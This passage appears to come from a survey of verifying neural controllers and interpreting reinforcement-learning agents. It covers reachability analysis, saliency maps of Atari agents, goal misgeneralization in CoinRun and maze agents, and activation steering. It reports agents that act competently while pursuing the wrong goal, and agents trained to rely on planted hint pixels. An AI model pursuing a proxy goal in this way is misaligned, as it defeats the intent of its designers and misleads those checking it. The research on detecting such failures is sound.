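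Like the bounds on a single network's outputs, these sets are usually too large, and here the excess can build up from step to step. Suppose the cart without random pushes starts between -1 and 1. A verifier that tracks only ranges computes that u lies between -0.5 and 0.5, so x′ lies between -1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps its range is about -58 to 58, while the real cart is within 0.001 of the goal. A verifier that keeps the formula u = -0.5x gets x′ = 0.5x and therefore the exact range, -0.5 to 0.5. Better tools are therefore designed to preserve such relations through the network, the dynamics and the sequence of steps.

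Developers compare these tools at ARCH-COMP, a yearly event whose neural controller category ran for the eighth time in 2026. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe 12 benchmarks, the same as in 2025, and stress that the aim is to survey the tools, not rank them. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's distance from the car ahead. The tool has to prove that the gap stays safe for five seconds after the car ahead brakes suddenly.

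In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) ran six tools on the 2025 benchmarks, with time divided into discrete steps. Their tool, CLIPPER, represents the whole loop as one graph and applies branch and bound to it. It can split the range of a state variable at any time step, whereas verifiers that check single decisions split only the network's inputs and units. CLIPPER proved the braking property in half a second, compared with 111 seconds for an older solver.

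Four of the 12 specifications were false. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight, more than any other tool, for systems with up to six state variables. It also calculated the reachable sets of an aircraft with 12 variables in 15 seconds, but that aircraft's specification is one of the false ones. No tool could handle a quadrotor with 12 variables or a spacecraft docking task with only four, so the number of variables isn't the only source of difficulty.

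CORA was faster than CLIPPER on vehicles that turn, probably because it encloses the states in more flexible shapes. CORA took 13 seconds to verify a unicycle-like vehicle whose controller has 500 hidden units, while CLIPPER took 79. CLIPPER uses boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and the smallest such box that holds a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area.

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) compares reachability analysis with certificates on the docking task that Mandal and colleagues used. Certificates proved both docking and safety, while reachability analysis gave no formal guarantee.

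The largest system with a proved property in these experiments is the lidar drone, which has eight variables, and the unicycle's network, with 500 hidden units, is about the largest network. These are tiny compared with the general-purpose robot policies that companies now want to deploy in homes. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the growth in complexity that made learned robot policies useful also limits confidence in them.

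### A second network and a model of the world

Marzari and colleagues object that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". Engineers have to verify two networks instead of one, and the result depends on a model of the world that may be wrong.

The first half of the objection is weaker. The second network doesn't have to be trusted, because the verifier checks its proposal, and the drone proofs used a quadratic formula instead of a second network. The verifier also analyses only one step, whereas reachability analysis must follow every step up to the time limit. But that single step combines the controller, the state estimator, the dynamics and V, and the verifier must check it throughout a region whose volume grows exponentially with the number of variables. Shi and colleagues concede that this may make verification impossible for large systems, however well the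 networks are trained.

The dependence on a model is a more serious limitation. Chang, Yang, Mandal, Shi and their co-authors demonstrated their controllers in computer models, so their results don't show how well the guarantees carry over to hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists creating correct and useful abstractions of the environment among the current challenges for reinforcement learning.

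Cameras make verification harder because the model must also include what the camera sees, and no equation gives the image of a runway from a given position. In 2025, Cai, Fan and Bak used a surrogate, a network trained to generate the camera image for each state, and verified the controller together with it. Such a proof covers only the generated images, and a real runway may have shadows or tyre marks that the surrogate never generates. Yang and colleagues leave images to future work.

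One way to handle uncertainty about the model is to prove the property for a whole set of models. If the cart's motor is g times as strong as assumed, then x′ = (1 - 0.5g)x, and V falls for every g between 0 and 4. An engineer who is sure that the motor has between half and three times the assumed strength therefore has a valid proof without knowing the exact figure. The proof does not cover a motor five times as strong as assumed.

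When no equations are available, the engineer can learn a model from data and allow for its error. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) describes a method that learns the dynamics, the controller and V together and uses error estimates to extend the proof to the real system. If the learned model of the cart is wrong by at most 0.1 per step, V still falls whenever the cart is more than 0.2 from its goal, so the cart is guaranteed to get close to the goal but not to reach it. According to Yang and colleagues, this method had handled only systems with two variables. The error bound must also still hold after deployment, when motors wear out and loads change.

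Another reply is to use the certificate while the system runs, in a program that, like a gridworld shield, blocks any action that would violate the barrier condition. If the program predicts the effect of each action with the same wrong model, it will approve the wrong actions, so it also needs to compare its predictions with sensor measurements. With the motor that is five times too strong, V more than doubles in the first step, although the proof requires it to fall by three quarters, and the program can immediately switch to a backup controller. The switch may still come too late. If positions 10 or more metres from the goal are unsafe and the cart starts 8 metres away, the first step takes it 12 metres past the goal.

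## Saliency maps of Atari agents

The certified controllers for drones and spacecraft work with a few variables that have plain meanings, such as height or speed, but an agent that learns Atari games from the screen receives thousands of pixel values. Nobody can write a specification about "the ball" for this agent, because no single input stands for the ball. Researchers therefore started by asking which parts of the screen affect the agent's decisions. They usually use a saliency map, a heat map laid over the screen that is brightest where the network's output is most sensitive to the pixels.

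### Grouping the states a network treats alike

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, recorded the 512 activations in the last hidden layer of DQNs during play, for each of 120,000 game states. They then applied t-SNE, a method that places points with similar values close together on a flat map. They coloured the map according to known facts about each state, such as the position of the ball, to see what neighbouring states had in common.

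In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side so the ball can get above the wall and destroy it from behind. Three clusters on the map contained states in which the agent was digging on the left. Once play entered these clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished. Another cluster contained states in which a bug let the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high value as those with a finished tunnel, so it apparently groups states by what happens next as well as by how they look. As with a probe, this grouping does not show that the policy uses the information.

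Zahavy and colleagues also drew saliency maps from gradients. For a screen s and an action a, the map shows the derivative ∂Q(s, a)/∂s, which is how much the network's value estimate changes for a tiny change in each pixel. In several games, the maps highlighted the digits of the displayed score. This might explain why the best networks of the time scored only around 450 points in Breakout. The first wall is worth 448 points, and a player who clears it gets an identical second wall, so only the score differs. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that the networks relied on the score digits and could not handle unfamiliar ones. They suggested training an agent that cannot see the score.

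### Blurring one patch at a time

Gradient maps are often hard to read, partly because a tiny change to individual pixels need not correspond to anything in the game. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred small patches of the screen instead. Their agents have two outputs, a score for each action (from the "actor") and an estimate of future reward (from the "critic"). The method works as follows:

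1. Take the current frame I, which has 80 by 80 grey pixels, and make a blurred copy A(I).
2. Choose a point (i, j) and mix the two images:

   Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 - M) + A(I) ⊙ M.

   The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask M is largest at (i, j) and falls towards 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so the new frame is blurred only near that point.
3. Run the network on both frames and compare the action scores:

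   S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) - π(Φ(I, i, j))‖².

The saliency S is half the sum of the squared changes in π, the network's scores before it converts them into probabilities. The method computes S at every fifth pixel in both directions, which makes 256 points per frame, and colours the screen by S.

For the critic's map, the value estimate takes the place of the action scores.

Suppose the scores for up, stay and down in Pong are 2, 0.5 and -1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 0.5 and 0. The saliency S is half the sum of the squared changes, ½(1² + 0² + 1²) = 1. If blurring an empty corner only lowers the first score to 1.9, S is 0.005, so the map shows the ball as bright and the corner as dark. But S can also be large when the decision doesn't change. A blur that raises all three scores by 1 gives an S of 1.5 but leaves the action probabilities the same, because they depend only on the differences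 between scores. Greydanus and colleagues used scores rather than probabilities because scores gave sharper maps.

Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent in over 95 per cent of games, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent was lining up this shot, its paddle was bright on the saliency map and the ball was not. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploits how predictable the game and this opponent are. In Breakout, the left part of the wall lit up on the critic's map within 20 frames and stayed bright for the next 70. They interpreted this as a "tunneling mode".

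### Agents trained on planted hints

Greydanus and colleagues also tested their method on agents they had deliberately given a fault. They added "hint pixels", which encoded the move a strong expert agent would make, to the top of each frame and trained networks to copy the expert. They trained control networks in the same way, but with random hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested, and the hint pixels were bright for the agents that had learned to rely on them.

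They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Can't tell | Agent with useful hints | Control agent (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency map | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. This is encouraging, but the study covered only one pair of agents and had no comparison group that watched the plain videos twice. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that the planted hints are also the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues checked a map against a known answer. This case was easy because the hint pixels are separate from the game and have only one meaning, whereas a bright patch on a wall of bricks could mean many things.

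### Moving the tunnel

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of reinforcement learning agents, drawn from 11 papers. All 46 treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 went on to explain what the agent had learned. Only three claims had further experimental support. Some could hardly be tested. For example, Zahavy and colleagues had written that a diver in the submarine game Seaquest was noticed but "misunderstood as an enemy", and it is unclear what observation would refute this.

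Atrey and colleagues proposed stating claims based on saliency maps as falsifiable hypotheses. If the tunnel in Breakout is bright because the agent has learned to recognise and aim at tunnels, the brightness should follow the tunnel when it moves. They tested this with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers edit the game state and draws the result as an ordinary frame, without blurs or grey squares.

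Shifting the bricks to the left weakened saliency on the tunnel, and shifting them to the right strengthened it. The paddle was on the right, so these shifts also changed its distance from the tunnel. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, preserved that distance but didn't produce a mirrored map either, so saliency depended on where on the screen the tunnel was. This counts against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, but it may still have learned to send the ball through a gap in one familiar place. The comparison also covered only the saliency maps, not where the agent then aimed.

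The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. The agent may have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or it may have used the score to look up its next move, which is possible because the game is deterministic.

Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score by resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less in all four cases, by differing amounts, mostly because it died earlier. The saliency of the score hardly changed. The map therefore correctly showed that the score mattered, which makes Zahavy and colleagues' suspicion about Breakout more plausible. But it did not show how the agent used the score or how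 badly the agent would play with a different one.

In the last test, enemies near the player seemed brighter in the saliency maps than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. But across 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency were weak, and they were positive for some enemies and negative for others. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations were between -0.06 and 0.04, and none were significant.

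### Why a heat map does not identify a concept

The game never produces a blurred patch of screen, so the network has never trained on one. Its response may be arbitrary, as the gridworld agents' responses were when the lava moved. A large change in output could mean that the network needed the information in that patch, or only that it was reacting to the unfamiliar blur.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, reduced this problem by removing whole objects. Their program finds each object on the screen, paints over it with the background colour to get a new screen s₀, and calculates

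w = Q(s, a) - Q(s₀, a).

If the agent expects 10 points with a ghost on the screen and 12 without it, w is 10 − 12 = −2, so the ghost counts as bad for the agent. Removing a pellet leaves an ordinary screen, but removing a ghost may not. Atrey and colleagues tested object maps in Amidar and found that they did no better than the other kinds of saliency map.

The second difficulty remains even with more realistic changes to the image. A saliency map shows which parts of the screen affect the agent's choices, but not which concepts the agent uses. The same highlighted bricks would fit an agent that recognises tunnels, one that always aims at the left edge, and one that counts the remaining bricks. These agents would behave alike in ordinary games and differ only when someone moves the tunnel.

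A dark area is just as ambiguous. If a network can get the same information from two places, blurring either one changes little, and both stay dark. The Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues has a memory, and their method blurs only the current frame, so the agent may infer the ball's position from earlier frames. A dark ball is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores the ball or has memorised a series of moves. A bright ball doesn't prove that the agent relies on it either, as the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle showed.

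Maier and colleagues found a misleading gradient in a system whose workings they knew completely. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can pass through, and its memory and screen output matched those of a standard emulator in all 64 games. In Space Invaders, the gradient from the joystick to the screen was exactly zero, even though the joystick moves the player's cannon. The console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which an infinitesimal change can't affect. After they smoothed this step, the gradient highlighted the edges of the cannon. They have not yet used the system to test explanations of trained agents.

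### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps for exploration, to suggest hypotheses that an experiment can then test. Greydanus and colleagues used them this way when their Ms. Pac-Man agent played badly. The maps did not highlight the ghosts, which led them to look at the rewards. They found that the agent received zero reward, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it. Anyone can check this in the game without relying on the maps.

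Some later work follows the recommendation. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks how saliency changes during training and combines this with experiments on behaviour. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), however, still treats gradients for inputs such as an aircraft's heading and the centre of a no-fly zone as direct evidence of what the agent prioritises.

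### Whether explanations help people

Even an accurate map is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Iyer and colleagues asked 40 participants to predict an agent's next move in Ms. Pac-Man. Those who saw object saliency maps were right 58.0 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for those who saw ordinary screenshots. The difference was not significant. The results varied greatly between scenes. In one, 75 per cent of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60 per cent of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards pellets. In another, the screenshot group did better.

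More information can also make people's predictions worse. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 people without AI training into four groups, who followed an agent through a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each action, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group with both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than the group with neither. Yet at three of the 14 decisions, the group with both made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. The bars did expose a fault in the agent, which expected large penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies, a leftover from random moves during training. The eight people who noticed this had all seen the bars.

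In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell what an agent is trying to achieve. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to die as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw game screens with explanations and chose among the four goals, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. With saliency maps, participants were right 22.5 per cent of the time. They did better with a sentence naming the agent's next move (28.7 per cent), a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps (34.9 per cent), and a video of the agent in a similar situation during training (53.0 per cent).

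The comparison puts saliency maps at a disadvantage, because each map explains a single move and a goal becomes apparent only over many. But people did not realise how little they had learned from the maps. Those who were "very confident" in their reading of a map were right only 24.4 per cent of the time. The most successful method lets people watch the agent play, so its success is not evidence that looking inside the network helps.

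Other explanations that helped people predict an agent's actions also describe its behaviour. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations written by a language model made people significantly better at predicting an agent's next action, and that their effect did not differ significantly from that of explanations by human experts. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) drew graphs of cause and effect in a strategy game, showing for example that more barracks lead to more soldiers. Eight experienced players answered all eight prediction questions correctly with these graphs, but only four of eight with scores for the importance of each input. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory, and the sample is too small to support a stronger conclusion.

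People who supervise an agent also need to notice when it gets worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) found that explanations comparing an agent's old and new versions help people avoid trusting an agent that has deteriorated. It also found a trade-off between how satisfied people were with an explanation and how good their decisions were.

An explanation can accurately report an agent's decisions without helping the people who work with it. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play the cooking game Overcooked with an agent that first selects a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and then carries it out. Some participants received text or speech messages telling them which subtask the network had actually selected. The messages did not significantly improve the team's performance,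 and participants who heard them as speech felt less of a bond with the agent.

The causal graphs of Zhang and colleagues have the opposite weakness. The researchers fit the graphs to recorded games and state that they are not meant to recover the network's own computations. Such a graph can help a person predict what an agent will do in familiar situations, but it helps little when the surroundings change, because two networks that played the recorded games identically would get the same graph.

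## CoinRun and maze agents that pursue the wrong goal

Two agents can make the same moves throughout training and still pursue different goals. If a game always puts a coin at the far right of the level, an agent that has learned to collect coins plays just like one that has learned to run to the right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in such games and then moved the coin.

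An agent in unfamiliar surroundings may stop doing anything sensible, like the lava-world agents that kept bumping into a wall. Langosco and colleagues call this a capability failure. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent still acts competently but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than what the reward function specifies. They consider this potentially more dangerous, since a competent agent can reach bad states that an incompetent one would reach only by accident. "Goal" here refers only to the agent's behaviour, not to anything the network represents.

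### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a randomly generated level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles competently on the way.

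Such an agent still collects many coins by running into them. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent, and better dodging could explain the difference. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than that, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

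Varying the coin's position during training largely corrects the fault. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level enabled the agent to handle coins anywhere. But the designers have to know which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reduces this dependence by favouring training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. This can only help if the two goals require different behaviour on some of the available levels.

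The agent may have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply running right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept running right. Yet the critic's value estimates peaked just before the wall. Across 950 images, these estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall, so an explanation of one would not reliably explain the other.

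Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to distinguish the two kinds of failure mathematically. They compare how probable a run would be if it came from an agent heading for some goal with how probable it would be if it came from a "device" that follows fixed rules about what is directly in front of it. They constructed example runs on a 20 by 20 grid and calculated negative log probabilities, where a lower number means a more probable run. Runs towards the goal's old position averaged 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. For runs that wandered randomly, the figures were 72 and 69. The calculation quickly becomes intractable as the environment grows.

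### Editing a network so that it misses buzzsaws

A year earlier, Jacob Hilton and four co-authors had examined the internals of a CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Their network was also trained with the coin always at the end. It takes a 64-by-64-pixel image and outputs a value estimate and probabilities for nine actions. They focused on the third of its five convolutional layers, which produces 32 grids of activations called channels. Each channel responds to certain visual patterns wherever they appear on the screen.

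They first calculated how much each activation contributes to the value estimate. Let a be the layer's activations and F(a) the estimate that the rest of the network computes from them. The contributions, called attributions, are

a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα.

This averages the gradient as all activations grow from zero to their actual values, then multiplies the average by the activations. The results add up to F(a) - F(0). Suppose the estimate rises one-for-one with a single activation until that activation reaches 1, then levels off. If the activation is 2, the gradient is 0, so an ordinary gradient saliency map would be dark. From 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The attribution is ½ × 2 = 1, which is the whole increase in the estimate.

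Next, they collected attributions from a few thousand images and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table as a combination of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern, or feature, is a mixture of channels, though most were nearly a single channel. They named each feature by looking at where on the screen it was strongest. Some features responded to buzzsaws, some to coins, and some to enemies moving left.

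These features helped explain individual mistakes. In one, a passing enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent has no memory, so it moved too far and hit the buzzsaw. In another, the value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for one step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background.

To test their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network. If v is the direction of a feature in the 32 channels, multiplying the activations by I - vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes that direction and leaves directions orthogonal to it unchanged. They built this into the weights of the next layer and ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels each network failed, by cause.

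| Feature removed | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Enemy moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left other failures roughly unchanged. This is much stronger evidence than a bright patch on a saliency map, because Hilton and colleagues predicted a specific failure and then observed it. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them, so the edited network must still detect many buzzsaws through other channels. Repeating the edit made the network at most about 50 per cent blind to buzzsaws before it damaged other abilities.

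### Why the coin feature was misleading

One of the features responded to coins and usually raised the value estimate. When other researchers later tested the same published network on levels where the coin had been moved, the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, even though a reader could reasonably have concluded from the feature that it was pursuing the coin.

Hilton and colleagues had urged caution because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate in training, so the attributions reveal little about what happens when the coin and the wall are in different places. They also explain the critic's value estimate, not the actor's choice of moves.

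Removing the coin feature with the editing method could have provided a better test. If the agent had still run to the end of each level, there would have been reason to suspect that it was not looking for coins. But the edits only partly blinded the agent, so this result would have needed a follow-up, and the simplest one is to move the coin.

### Do readable features need varied training?

Hilton and colleagues found readable features only in networks trained on many game levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that readable features usually form at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if, and only if, the training situations vary enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the readable features in their network detected objects. A network trained on few game levels can memorise details of each one instead of learning a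 general buzzsaw detector.

To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks for each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers independently judged whether each network's eight main features made sense. These are averages for four of the seven settings:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
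| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is clear, but the judgements were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The researchers could also partly guess the number of levels from the displays, and they stopped once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Even when they also varied the game's graphics, another technique that generates images to activate a chosen unit still produced only clouds of colour.

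The hypothesis also suggests why the coin feature was unreliable. The levels varied in layout, but the coin was always beside the final wall, so training did not require the network to distinguish the coin from the wall.

### Redirecting a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in 100,000 random mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 region in the top right corner. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It contains readable features, which fits the diversity hypothesis, but this is weak support without a comparison network trained on fewer mazes.

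They first studied the agent in 5,239 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome from three distances with 82.4 per cent accuracy, so the choice was not just random. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was short, even after they allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it.

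A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels with high activations at the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced their activations with those from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the square where the paths diverge in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

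They then set a single activation out of 32,768, in channel 55, to 5.5. The agent often walked towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how reliably they could steer the agent, they removed the cheese, chose a target square, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path to it, (p₁p₂…pₜ)^(1/t). For mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they changed only channel 55 and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels.

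These figures are per-move probabilities, not success rates. If every correct move had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a detour or pause about 1.3 per cent of the time, since 0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013. At 0.695, it would do so about 2.6 per cent of the time. The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for targets far from the route to the top right corner. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

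### What the cheese vector removes

Mini and colleagues also changed the whole layer. They recorded its activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present and again with the cheese removed, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every step in 100 mazes, the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese.

This result is guaranteed at the starting square, because subtracting the difference gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. The same vector also works after the agent has moved, which is not guaranteed. It works in other mazes too, but only if their cheese is within about two squares of the original position. Adding the vector does not make the agent pursue cheese more strongly. The vector therefore seems to encode the presence of cheese at a particular location rather than a general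 tendency to seek cheese, and subtracting it mostly hides the cheese from the agent.

They made a second vector by comparing a maze with a version whose open path reaches further into the top right corner. Adding the vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away, so this method could not remove the agent's corner-seeking.

A stricter test of the 11 channels gave a weaker result. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from another maze with cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behaviour. Averaged over all squares in 30 mazes, this replacement changed the action probabilities by 0.88 per cent, compared with 1.26 per cent when the cheese could be anywhere, so most of the effect did not depend on the cheese's position. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the corresponding changes were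 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. Mini and colleagues call these results "somewhat weaker than expected", though an average over all squares can hide large changes at the few squares where the agent has to choose.

The experiments establish causal control over part of a goal representation. But Mini and colleagues chose this network because they already knew it pursued the wrong goal, and they found the channels by moving the cheese and looking for activations that moved with it. Those channels track the cheese, the intended goal, and the researchers did not find corresponding channels for the corner.

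Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) also relied on a hunch about behaviour when they studied a much larger agent in *Interpretability in Action*. The agent, VPT, has 250 million parameters and usually begins a game of Minecraft by chopping down a tree. The researchers knew that image networks often rely on superficial features, so they placed a motionless villager in brown clothes under some leaves. The agent punched the villager to death in about 30 per cent of episodes. Studying the network's attention gave the researchers clues about how it uses its six-second memory, but they found this mistake by staging the scene.

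### Searching without a list of concepts

A probe can only detect information that a researcher has thought to test for. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, probes agents in a navigation task for representations of their surroundings and plans. Sparse autoencoders let researchers search for concepts without choosing them first.

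Sparse autoencoders address a problem called superposition, in which a network stores several features in overlapping combinations of activations. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) notes that, because of superposition, no single activation stands for anything as specific as the gripper grasping a black bowl. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the original activations from them. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) fits one to 500 runs of a robot policy to look for patterns associated with success and failure. This autoencoder has 2,048 features and keeps the 64 strongest at each step. A person still has to work out what each feature means.

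*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a small transformer trained partly by reinforcement learning. The agent puts shapes into four buckets according to one of two hidden rules. Its only feedback is whether each move is accepted, so it has to try one rule and switch if a move fails. One of the autoencoder's features was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle into bucket 1. About half of these moves succeeded, as one would expect if the agent was testing a rule.

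Tan and colleagues then selected the features that were at least 80 per cent accurate for each concept. For buckets, at least one selected feature was active in every relevant decision. But when any of these features was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51 per cent of the time. They had also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores, so some features would be expected to match the chosen bucket. They used the autoencoder only to analyse recorded activations, so they did not test whether changing these features would change the agent's strategy.

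An intervention is harder to judge in a robot than in a language model, whose output people can read. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) argues that researchers have to judge interventions on robots by closed-loop behaviour. A feature may change a single motor command without affecting whether the robot completes its task.

For small tasks, engineers can avoid this search by training a readable policy from the start. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* includes a case study on detecting goal misgeneralisation with a decision tree. The task resembles the lava world. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place.

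### Predicting goals from the training history

Another approach is to predict the goal from how the agent was trained. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents to seek objects such as a red cross, some of them in two stages with different objects. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects for 100 episodes per pair. In the agents trained without distracting objects, preferences were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.7 per cent of held-out pairs.

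Goals learned in the first training stage often persisted after the second. The agents tended to follow shape more than colour. By contrast, an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, so a general rule such as "networks prefer shape" is unreliable. Brown and Young's method instead represents an agent's preferences with a few variables and simulates how each training stage would change them. It predicted the agents' choices well, even for types of training it had not been fitted to, but all the agents were in simple mazes.

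Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer an explanation of why an agent may learn a wrong goal first. In their grid, the cheese is in the top left corner in some episodes and anywhere in the others. The agent typically begins by moving up or left at random. It then learns to head for the corner, collecting the cheese if it is on the way, and only later learns to go straight for the cheese. Stopping training at the middle stage would therefore leave an agent that seeks the corner.

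They measured the complexity of each policy with the local learning coefficient λ, which is lower when a larger range of nearby weights gives almost the same performance. Over 25 training runs, the average estimates for the three stages were 28, 126 and 329. In their theory, an idealised learner that has seen n episodes favours the policy with the lowest value of

nG + λ log n,

where G is the regret, the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return. With few episodes, a simple policy can win despite its higher regret. Suppose that seeking the corner costs 0.05 more regret than seeking the cheese. With the measured difference in λ of about 203, the learner would switch to the cheese after roughly 43,000 episodes.

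Elliott and colleagues have not yet worked out how closely ordinary training follows this idealised learner. A jump in λ can show a developer that the policy has changed, but not what its new goal is. To identify the stages, the researchers compared the network's action probabilities in all 14,520 states with those of policies they had described in advance.

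## A Sokoban agent that plans ahead

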